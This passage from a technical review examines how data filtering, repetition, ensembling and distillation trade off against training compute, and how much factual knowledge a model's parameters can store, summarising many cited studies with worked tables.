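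The test also never required the RefinedWeb model to repeat data. A developer with enough compute to train for ten epochs on the higher-quality text could instead train for several epochs on a larger dataset. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, a few epochs on RefinedWeb will beat many epochs on DCLM-Baseline.

Like the Marin team, Fang and colleagues varied how often each part of the text appeared in training. They took 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline with its natural share of duplicates and selected 138 billion for training. When they let the best documents appear up to five times and the worse ones less often, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2 on the same 22 tasks, now on a scale of 100, compared with 34.1 when they left the number of copies unchanged.

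The best filtering threshold can loosen as compute grows, even when text is plentiful. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to the training questions of benchmarks. They trained over 500 models at compute budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Their filter beat DCLM-Baseline at every budget, matching its performance with about half the compute. A filter can therefore keep its advantage while compute grows a thousandfold, as long as fresh text doesn't run out. This counts against a simple application of Sutton's bitter lesson.

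The best share of the text to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23, even though no text was repeated. This is probably because the highest-ranked documents resemble each other, so a larger model soon needs more variety than they offer, while a small model still has plenty to learn from them.

If the share keeps growing tenfold for every thousandfold increase in compute, it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a rough guess, since even the figure for 10^23 lies beyond the largest models the researchers trained. The trend also suggests only when the quality classifier, the last step of the pipeline, might stop helping. The researchers had already filtered their pool with the simple rules, so the trend can't be used to predict the effect of removing those rules too.

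Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that the ranking of filters often changes as training is scaled up. They built 23 versions of a Common Crawl dataset with different filters and rewriting methods, and trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a separate scaling law to each version and found that cleaning the data changed the law's exponents as well as its coefficients. A dataset with a high coefficient and a high exponent starts with a worse loss but improves faster, so it can perform poorly in a small experiment and still be a good choice for a large run.

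Removing exact duplicates reduced the dataset to 83% of its original size and, according to the paper's fits, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100. That factor is uncertain because it depends on the fitted value of the irreducible loss, which was 0.50 before removing duplicates and 0.05 after. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives 1.82. Although the evaluation text differs, values so close to zero suggest that the experiments couldn't determine this constant reliably. The finding that rankings cross is better supported than the size of any particular saving.

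### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the developer removes no data. To find the lowest loss achievable with each dataset given unlimited compute, they trained models of several sizes on it for many different lengths of time and took the best result.

All of Common Crawl was far too large for these experiments, so the researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They applied the filters to the samples, so each filter removed about the same share as it would from all of Common Crawl. The models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, the researchers compared the raw text with five filtered versions.

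| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
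| DCLM-Baseline | The best of RefinedWeb by a quality classifier, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the raw text than on the first four filtered versions even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 epochs. Models with 330 million parameters or more started out worse on the raw text but eventually did better on it than on any filtered version. The larger the model, the earlier this happened. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw text had the lowest loss overall, 3.37.

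DCLM-Baseline had only 14 million tokens in this test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of it, more than the RefinedWeb version had, and training on the raw text still gave better results. They also measured loss on three collections of fairly clean text, C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, which should have favoured the filters if anything.

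"Raw" doesn't mean worthless, though. Nearly three-quarters of the sample failed the English filter, and much of that is presumably ordinary writing in other languages. To find out how much real junk a model can tolerate, the researchers added two kinds of it to the raw sample:

- **Random strings.** They invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents that contain no information at all.
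- **Shuffled documents.** They took further pages from Common Crawl and put the words of each page in random order.

Random strings and shuffled documents both hurt the smallest model. As the models grew, the harm from random strings shrank towards zero, and shuffled documents became useful. Models with 330 million parameters, trained over about 11 billion tokens, did better with shuffled documents than without them, unless the shuffled set was eight times as large as the original sample. Even then, the loss was still falling when training stopped.

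A shuffled page still shows which words occur together. If "France", "capital" and "Paris" often share a page, a model can learn that they are related without a single correct sentence. A large model can also detect from the first few words that a page is shuffled, and keep what it learns there separate from what it learns from normal text. The benefit of the shuffled pages disappeared on the first word of a document, where the model has no earlier words to use.

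Subramanyam and colleagues found that half-garbled documents added almost nothing to training, but their language experiments used only one small model. The two results are consistent if only larger models can learn from bad text.

Text that looks normal but is wrong should be more harmful, because a model can't distinguish it from correct text. If enough pages give Copenhagen as the capital of France, the model will learn that. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The other three subjects showed similar or larger margins. This was a small check on subjects with unusual keywords, and it didn't cover topics that attract much misinformation, such as health.

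### The projection to 10^30 FLOP

The larger the pool, the longer a model has to train before raw text gives better results than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with RefinedWeb, a filtered dataset, at several sample sizes. For a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on a sample of 670 million tokens, three epochs on 2 billion, and ten on 10 billion. A sample 15 times larger therefore took about 150 times as many training tokens. Larger models needed fewer epochs, and for an 80-million-parameter model, raw text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

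The researchers estimated the crossing point for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens under two assumptions about how developers will train. Both led to about 10^30 FLOP. The formula C = 6ND gives the size of the training runs this implies.

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Epochs over the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
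| 4 epochs | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

The agreement offers limited reassurance because the two runs have almost nothing in common except their compute. The second would train a model on fewer than 6 tokens per parameter, which no developer would choose today. Each projection also extends a line fitted to at most five points, one for each model size, so the reported near-perfect fit is weak evidence that the line continues. On the largest sample, the 1-billion-parameter model reached its crossing point at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and 10^30 FLOP is more than a billion times as much compute.

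A sample of a few billion tokens also contains far fewer duplicates than the full pool, because two random web pages are rarely copies of each other. One epoch over Common Crawl already repeats a lot of text. Mohri and colleagues mention this but don't expect it to change their general conclusion. Duplication could still move the crossing point a long way, because the advantage of raw text is that it gives the model something new.

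The researchers also note that they tested only dense models, without post-training and without synthetic text, which could make up for some of the text that filters remove. Their pool ends before 2023, so it has little AI-generated text, and they don't know whether the growing amount of such text will do harm.

They also compared only fixed filters, which keep or discard each document, and used no weighting. This limits the result's practical meaning more than the uncertain exponent does. A developer can keep the whole pool and still show the model good pages more often than bad ones. Training on raw text is the special case in which every page has the same weight, so a well-chosen weighting can't do worse. Knowing which pages are better would still be useful even if every filter eventually does worse than raw text.

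The projection is a rough indication that removing the simplest filters won't be worthwhile for a long time. Today's largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, around 2,000 times less than the projected amount.

### Classifiers that raise scores but not loss

Mohri and colleagues judged datasets mainly by loss, while builders of web filters usually look at benchmark scores. The choice of measure affects how well filtering appears to work. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on text that quality classifiers had selected from a large web dataset. Each classifier used a different set of high-quality examples.

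Stricter selection generally improved the models' scores on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. Surprisingly, their loss in predicting the high-quality examples usually fell at first and then rose as selection became stricter. With two of the example sets, the strictest selection led to a higher loss than no filtering.

A classifier ranks pages by how much more common their type is among the good examples than on the web, rather than by how typical they are of the good examples. Suppose encyclopedia-style articles make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while worked science problems make up 1% and 0.1%. The articles are twice as common among the good examples as on the web, and the science problems are ten times as common. A strict classifier therefore keeps the science problems and drops the articles, even though articles make up far more of the good examples.

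Filtering with a classifier helps on exams because the pages least like the ordinary web tend to resemble exam questions. In one experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to build a high-quality dataset large enough to train on directly. They then used that dataset as the examples for a second classifier and kept only the 1% of text it ranked highest. A model trained on the first dataset scored 50.1%, and one trained on the doubly filtered text scored 53.8%. They conclude that classifiers are useful mainly for removing bad text, and that small "golden" datasets work better as a guide for filtering than as training text.

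A strict classifier can therefore be a good choice for benchmark scores but a bad one for predicting text in general. Mohri and colleagues checked three easy benchmarks and saw roughly the same crossings as with loss, though the results were much noisier. No one has shown that the crossing comes at the same budget for harder benchmarks such as MMLU. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, repeated DCLM-Baseline text had a larger lead over RefinedWeb on MMLU than on the 22-task average.

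### Getting more out of the same text

Repeating text in the usual way is a fairly crude use of extra compute. Kim and colleagues looked for better uses, limiting themselves to 200 million tokens of DCLM text but allowing unlimited compute. The standard approach of training larger models for more epochs soon led to overfitting, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

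Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and the loss then kept falling as the models grew. They also trained several models on the same text with different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than their estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

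| Method | Best loss on 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, model size without limit | 3.43 (projected) |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, number without limit | 3.34 (projected) |
| Ensemble, both size and number without limit | 3.17 (projected) |

They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement. The gains were about as large with 1.6 billion tokens, the most they tried.

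Other methods bring smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hide random parts of the text during training, and estimate that this has the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much distinct text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises earlier advice on repeated data for keeping the same training settings at every scale.

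If a fivefold gain held for large runs, the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline would be as useful as about 19 trillion under standard training, and developers could keep using strict filters for longer. But the same methods would also get more out of raw text, so it isn't clear which way they would move the crossing point. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay up to 0.5. Kim and colleagues used values up to 3.2, but with lower learning rates, which cancels much of the difference. Nobody has yet compared raw and filtered text using ensembles.

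### The budgets at which filtering pays

Whether a filter helps depends on how many times the developer has to repeat the remaining data. The table shows the training compute at which a model reaches four epochs. In most experiments, repetition does little harm up to that point. The table uses the sizes of the public DCLM datasets.

| Dataset | Tokens | Four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter | Four epochs at 600 tokens per parameter |
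|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline (strict) | 3.8 trillion | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| RefinedWeb (simple rules) | 24 trillion | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Full pool (no filter) | 240 trillion | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 9 × 10^27 FLOP |

Strict filtering clearly helps below about 10^24 FLOP. This range covers nearly all academic work and most small models, and all the large compute multipliers for data curation come from it. The last column somewhat understates the budgets because overtrained models tolerate more repetition. Under Chai and Xiong's formula, repeated tokens keep half their value up to about 12 epochs at 600 tokens per parameter, which would raise those budgets about ninefold.

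For training runs of roughly 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, the best choice is probably to filter more loosely and repeat the best text more often. Better pipelines raise this range by keeping more clean text. Liang's language-model curation, for example, kept 17.1 trillion tokens of clean text, over four times as many as DCLM-Baseline.

At the budget of today's largest runs, training on 600 tokens per parameter would take about 59 epochs of DCLM-Baseline or 9 of RefinedWeb. No public filtered web dataset is large enough for that by itself, so developers at this scale need looser filters, synthetic text or sources outside the open web. The simple rules still seem worth keeping, since the only estimate of when they stop helping is 10^30 FLOP. However, a compute multiplier measured for a strict filter in a small experiment will overstate how much compute that filter saves in a run of this size.

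## Does distillation save compute or depend on compute already spent?

A distilled model usually takes far less compute to train than its teacher did. Whether this really saves compute depends on how much of the teacher's compute should count towards the student, and on what the student would have learned from ordinary text with the same compute.

Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, measured whether distillation saves compute in pretraining and whether it depends on compute already spent. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of C4. In some runs they varied the student's size and training length while keeping the teacher fixed, and in others they did the reverse. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The researchers then fitted one scaling law to 73 ordinary training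 runs and another to 697 distillation runs.

### The distillation scaling law

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation:

L_S = L_T + G × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N_S is the student's size, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. The bracket resembles the Chinchilla law, with constants of its own. Larger students imitate better, and so do students that train for longer. The factor G depends on the teacher:

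G = L_T^(−c) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L_0))^(1/f))^(−k)

L_0 is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c, d, f and k are fitted constants. If the teacher's loss is high compared with L_0, G is close to zero and the student nearly matches the teacher's loss. As the teacher improves, G grows, so the student has a better model to imitate but imitates it less closely. The law matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

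The formula does not include the teacher's size or training length. When Busbridge and colleagues plotted the students' losses against the teachers' losses, teachers of every size fell on the same curve. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produced equally good students if the two teachers had equal losses. This is plausible because the teacher influences the student only through its probabilities. Choosing the smaller of two such teachers saves compute, since it takes less to run.

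### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Lowering the teacher's loss reduces the first term of the law and raises the second. Past some point, the second term rises by more than the first falls, which is called the capacity gap.

With the published constants, a student with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens reaches a loss of 2.20 under the best teacher, which has a loss of about 2.0. The student's loss is 2.25 with a weaker teacher, whose loss is 2.2, and about the same with a far stronger one, whose loss is 1.6. Ordinary training does just as well, at 2.24. The result for the strongest teacher is a long extrapolation, because such a teacher would need roughly 350 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens. But the researchers also saw students get worse in their own runs when the teacher was too strong.

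They also proved that it happens in a simplified model, where the truth is a sum of separate parts and each learner has a limited total strength to spread over the parts it can represent. Suppose there are eight parts of strength 1, and the squares of a learner's strengths can add up to at most 2. A teacher that can represent only two parts gives each of them full strength, while a teacher that can represent all eight has to give each a strength of 0.5, but is closer to the truth overall. A student that can represent only two parts copies them at full strength from the first teacher but at half strength from the second, because the second teacher has used much of its capacity on parts the student can't represent.

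### How ordinary training catches up

The advantage of distillation shrinks as the student trains longer. The table applies the two fitted laws to a 1-billion-parameter student. Its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, which gives it a loss of 1.97.

| Student's training tokens | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.27 |
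| 100 billion | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| 1 trillion | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 10 trillion | 2.10 | 2.11 |

The lines cross at around 3 trillion tokens, though the differences in the last two rows are smaller than the error of the fit. Distillation changes how quickly a model learns but not what a billion parameters can represent. With unlimited text, distillation from a perfectly chosen teacher reaches the same loss as ordinary training, and any other teacher leaves the student with a slightly higher loss. Larger students take longer to reach their limit, so the lines cross later for them.

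Many small models now train on thousands of tokens per parameter. At that ratio, distillation should no longer lower the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model, which might help explain why developers report conflicting results. Google found that distillation during pretraining improved its Gemma models, while another group found that it made a model worse. Busbridge and colleagues, who cite the second result, suggest starting with distillation and switching to ordinary text later in the run, but they didn't test this.

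### Counting the teacher's compute

In their analysis, distillation beats ordinary training only if the student's training stays below the crossing point and the teacher either already exists or has other uses.

Distillation takes compute to train the teacher, to run it on every token the student trains on, and to train the student. Training the student takes the usual 6 operations per parameter per token, and running the teacher takes 2 operations per teacher parameter for each token. For the 1-billion-parameter student trained on a trillion tokens, training the student takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, running the teacher takes 2 × 10^22, and training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10^22. Running the teacher takes more compute than training it, because it processes five times as many tokens for the student as it trained on.

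| What the developer pays for | Compute per student (FLOP) | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Student only, using stored predictions | 6 × 10^21 | 1 |
| Student and teacher's predictions | 2.6 × 10^22 | 4.3 |
| Student, predictions and teacher's training | 3.8 × 10^22 | 6.3 |
| The same, with ten students sharing the teacher and its predictions | 9.2 × 10^21 | 1.5 |

Even in the first row the developer gains nothing, because training on a trillion tokens gives a loss of 2.14 with or without the teacher. A developer who stores the teacher's predictions can save space by keeping only the most likely words, but this produces a worse student unless the student also trains on the real next word.

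Distillation looks better in a shorter run. With 20 billion tokens, it brings the same student to a loss of 2.27, which ordinary training needs about 62 billion tokens to reach. The table shows the compute multiplier under different ways of counting compute. The 3-billion-parameter teacher was overtrained on 5 trillion tokens, so its loss is about the same as the 10-billion-parameter teacher's.

| Way of reaching a loss of 2.27 | Compute (FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
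|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.7 × 10^20 | 1 |
| Distillation, predictions already stored | 1.2 × 10^20 | 3.1 |
| Distillation, running the 3-billion-parameter teacher | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.6 |
| Distillation, running the 10-billion-parameter teacher | 5.2 × 10^20 | 0.7 |
| Distillation, training and running the 10-billion-parameter teacher | 1.25 × 10^22 | 0.03 |

These multipliers are rough, because a 1% error in the loss changes the number of tokens a lot, but the ranking is more reliable. The same student, with the same loss, represents a threefold saving or a thirtyfold increase in compute, depending on whether the teacher's compute is counted. If a developer trained the 10-billion-parameter teacher only for such students, about 50 of them would have to share it and its stored predictions before the total compute fell below that of ordinary training.

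A teacher is usually a product that its developer would have built anyway. DeepSeek released R1 for general use and also made six students from it. For developers in that position, distillation requires no extra compute to train the teacher. Comparisons in post-training also treat the teacher as already trained. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* reports that reinforcement learning without a teacher typically takes several times to tens of times more GPUs and training time than distillation, but this comparison excludes the training of R1.

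### Loss and task performance

Busbridge and colleagues predicted loss and could learn little about harder tasks, because most of their models scored close to chance on MMLU and GSM8K. The models were trained on C4, a web text dataset that is poor preparation for either benchmark.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested whether the teacher's loss is still all that matters when the goal is task performance. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They then used each teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens, with a mixture of the real next word and the teacher's probabilities as the target. The table shows how much better some of these students did than with ordinary training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

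| Teacher | Teacher's perplexity | Perplexity on similar text | Perplexity on other text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 16.3 | 1.2% worse | 0.5% worse | 1.3% better |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion tokens | 12.1 | 1.0% better | 3.5% better | 1.5% better |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion tokens | 10.2 | 3.3% better | 7.6% better | 4.3% better |
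| 8 billion, 30 billion tokens | 10.0 | 3.2% better | 5.4% better | 4.3% better |
| 8 billion, 300 billion tokens | 6.8 | 4.0% better | 7.2% better | 2.8% better |

The law holds well on text like the training data. The third and fourth teachers have nearly the same perplexity and help the student equally, although one is almost five times the size of the other. On other kinds of text, the smaller teacher, which was trained for longer, helps more. The strongest teacher gives a smaller gain on benchmarks than either of these two. So a developer who picks a teacher by its loss alone may pick the wrong one.

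The benchmark gains are small. A 4.3% improvement on a score of 40% is less than 2 percentage points. Lu and Liu also chose the best mixture separately for each measure after seeing the results, which slightly inflates every teacher's results. The larger improvements on unfamiliar text are harder to dismiss.

In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that ordinary training eventually catches up with distillation, using overtrained models of roughly 1 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B as the teacher. They fitted curves to estimate where each model's loss would level off with unlimited compute. For models that read tokens, the estimate was 0.941 bits per byte with distillation and 0.957 with ordinary training. This appears to contradict Busbridge and colleagues, who expect distillation to have no lasting advantage. But the longest runs used about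 220 billion tokens, well short of the roughly 3 trillion at which the two methods should meet, so the fitted curves are a poor guide to the final losses.

They also trained models that read text one byte at a time. For these, ordinary training levelled off at a lower loss than distillation, as the law predicts. In one version, though, the distilled model had higher projected accuracy on six benchmarks (52.4% against 51.6%) despite its higher projected loss (0.898 against 0.889). Distillation may therefore still be worthwhile when it no longer gives a lower loss, but a projected difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy is weak evidence.

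### Students that surpass their teachers

A student can have a lower loss than its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues observed this when the student was larger than the teacher and trained on a moderate amount of text. With more training, the student's loss rose back towards the teacher's. A larger student can represent everything its teacher does, so with enough examples it learns to copy the teacher's mistakes too. Their formula can't reproduce this effect because it always predicts a student loss above the teacher's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a similar pattern in linear models, where the student improves on its teacher only if limited examples or capacity keep it from copying the teacher too closely.

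The law covers pretraining on existing text, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so it might not apply to reasoning models. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, ran the closest equivalent study for mathematics. They took five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and improved each with reinforcement learning on school and competition problems. They then used each improved model to teach each of the original five, giving 25 combinations.

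Every student that was larger than its teacher passed the teacher's score at some point in training. The 14-billion-parameter student peaked at 77.7% with the smallest teacher. With a teacher of its own size it reached 87.3%, about the same as when it was trained directly with reinforcement learning. A tiny teacher can thus bring out ability that a large student already has, and training that teacher takes much less reinforcement learning compute than training the student directly. However, the student in this case scored nearly 10 points lower than it did with a teacher of its own size.

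The capacity gap appeared too. The smallest student peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one and 37.7% with the largest. Across all the runs, the student's share of wrong answers at its peak followed

1 − S = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^0.27 × (1 − T)^0.95

where S and T are the scores of student and teacher as fractions, and N_S and N_T are their sizes in billions of parameters, with N_T capped at the student's size. If two teachers have the same score and one is half the size of the other, the smaller one leaves the student with about 17% fewer errors. This departs from the pretraining law, in which size has no effect of its own. The evidence for it is weak, however. Larger teachers nearly always scored higher, so Bao and colleagues could separate size from score only by adding five extra runs. Each combination also ran once, and the peak is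 the best result on the test questions themselves.

For student models that learn from written solutions, the capacity gap seems to matter less than whether distillation helps at all. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated earlier experiments on mathematics and also compared the students' scores before and after distillation, which the earlier experiments had not done. Distillation lowered the score in most cases. The students were recent models that already had extensive training in mathematics.

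They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead and compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters. Distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and 8 of those showed signs of a capacity gap. But when one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students were at least as good as the other's, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more correct examples. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) instead trains the teacher to write solutions that a small student can imitate.

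### What access to a teacher is worth

A developer can avoid training its own teacher by collecting answers from another company's model. Generating those answers takes very little compute by frontier standards. A model with 200 billion active parameters uses 4 × 10^22 FLOP to write 100 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models. That is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. A later report by three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation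 Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and says that it significantly shortens their timelines and lowers their training costs.

The accusers have commercial and political reasons to stress the damage, and China rejects the charge. US developers face similar complaints. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes widespread accusations that the US developers trained on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, a US company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

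The scale of these campaigns is good evidence that developers value a strong teacher model, but much weaker evidence of how much compute it saved them. Measuring that saving would require training the same model again without the copied answers.

Model outputs may also be getting harder to obtain. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. But Tom's Hardware reports that some buyers purchase from third parties the logs of legitimate customers' conversations with the models.

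## Which abilities fit in a small model?

A small model can learn only what fits in its parameters, however good its teacher is, and some abilities seem to take up much less room than others. Xiao and colleagues, who introduced capability density, found that the number of parameters needed to reach a given benchmark score halves about every three months. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts and found almost no improvement at a given size in nearly three years.

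### How fast capability density grows

To calculate a model's density, Xiao and colleagues have to know how large a reference model would need to be to match its scores. They couldn't train reference models of every size, and small ones score close to chance on most benchmarks, so they estimated the scores of larger ones in two steps:

1. They trained six models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and measured each one's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, including reasoning steps that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written. They fitted a scaling law to these losses, L = aN^−α + bD^−β, which predicts the loss of a larger reference model.
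2. They measured the loss and the scores of stronger open models and fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a loss into a score.

To find a model's density, they apply the steps in reverse. They convert the model's score to a loss, then use that loss to find the size of a reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

They did this for 29 open pretrained models on five benchmarks: MMLU, the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, a set of competition problems called MATH, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The highest density that any model had reached by time t followed

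ln(ρ_max) = At + B

with A about 0.007 per day, which means that density doubled every 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model called MiniCPM matched or beat Mistral 7B, which had come out four months earlier and was almost three times the size. The journal version, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months. Tsinghua University, where half of the researchers work, attributes gains in density to better model designs, training algorithms and data processing.

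Longer training also raises density, the measure of how much ability fits in a given size. The formula's reference models are trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on more text counts as denser even if its data and design are no better. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches a 19-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Its density is therefore 2.7, but training it takes 15 times as much compute as training the same model on 1 trillion tokens.

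The trend also can't continue for long. If density doubles every 3.5 months, it grows about 1,250-fold in three years, and a 56-million-parameter model would match a 70-billion-parameter model from three years earlier. A model that small might solve many of the same puzzles, but it would have too few parameters to store the larger model's facts.

### How many facts a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much space facts take up in a model in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, and employer, and trained models on short biographies of them. Because the facts are random, a model can't work them out from other facts and has to store them.

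The amount of information in a fact is the number of yes-or-no choices, or bits, needed to specify it. Specifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16. A whole biography takes about 50 bits, so 20 million of them contain about a billion bits.

Models of many sizes and designs, trained on biographies, stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. They could also answer questions about the people described, so they had learned more than the wording of the biographies. A fact can be worded differently each time it appears, so 1,000 appearances don't require 1,000 epochs. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass over Common Crawl might include the capital of the United States a million times.

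Other experiments give different figures. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random token sequences and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They measured this on models with at most 7 million parameters, so applying it to large models is a long extrapolation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels, in which models stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure of 2 bits is the most relevant here because it comes from facts stated in sentences.

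| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | 3 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 3 billion bits | 1 trillion bits |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 6 billion bits | 2 trillion bits |
| Random tokens | 3.6 | 11 billion bits | 3.6 trillion bits |

At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model can hold 0.75 gigabytes of facts and a trillion-parameter model can hold 250 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. The smaller model could hold less than half of those 14 billion bits, even if it used none of its parameters for grammar or reasoning. There are far more obscure facts outside Wikipedia. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public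 database, would take about a trillion parameters.

Better data helps a model get closer to its limit. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. With 1,000 appearances the loss was only 1.3-fold, so a developer can repair most of the damage by repeating the useful text. Putting a marker, such as a website's name, in front of every useful passage cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. None of these measures raised the limit above 2 bits per parameter.

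Heavy compression lowers the limit. Storing each weight in 8 bits had no effect on capacity, but 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Two 4-bit parameters take up the same memory as one 8-bit parameter but hold 1.4 bits of knowledge instead of 2. A developer who wants a small model to store as many facts as possible should therefore stop at 8 bits, at least with the rounding method used in this experiment.

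A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and its training compute depends on those active parameters. A developer can therefore add room for facts without a proportional increase in the compute per token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, and these stored only 1.3 times less than dense models with the same total size. The facts still have to appear in the training text often enough for the model to learn them.

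### Obscure facts and the time trend

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, ranging from ones nearly every model answers correctly to ones hardly any does. GPT-5 wrote many of the easy questions. Most of the hard ones come from Wikidata and records of computer scientists. The model typically has to give a museum's founding date, or a researcher's field and one of their papers.

Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into tiers. For example, a question belongs in the third tier if a 32-billion-parameter model answers it correctly and a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't. After Li removed questions with ambiguous names, 1,311 remained.

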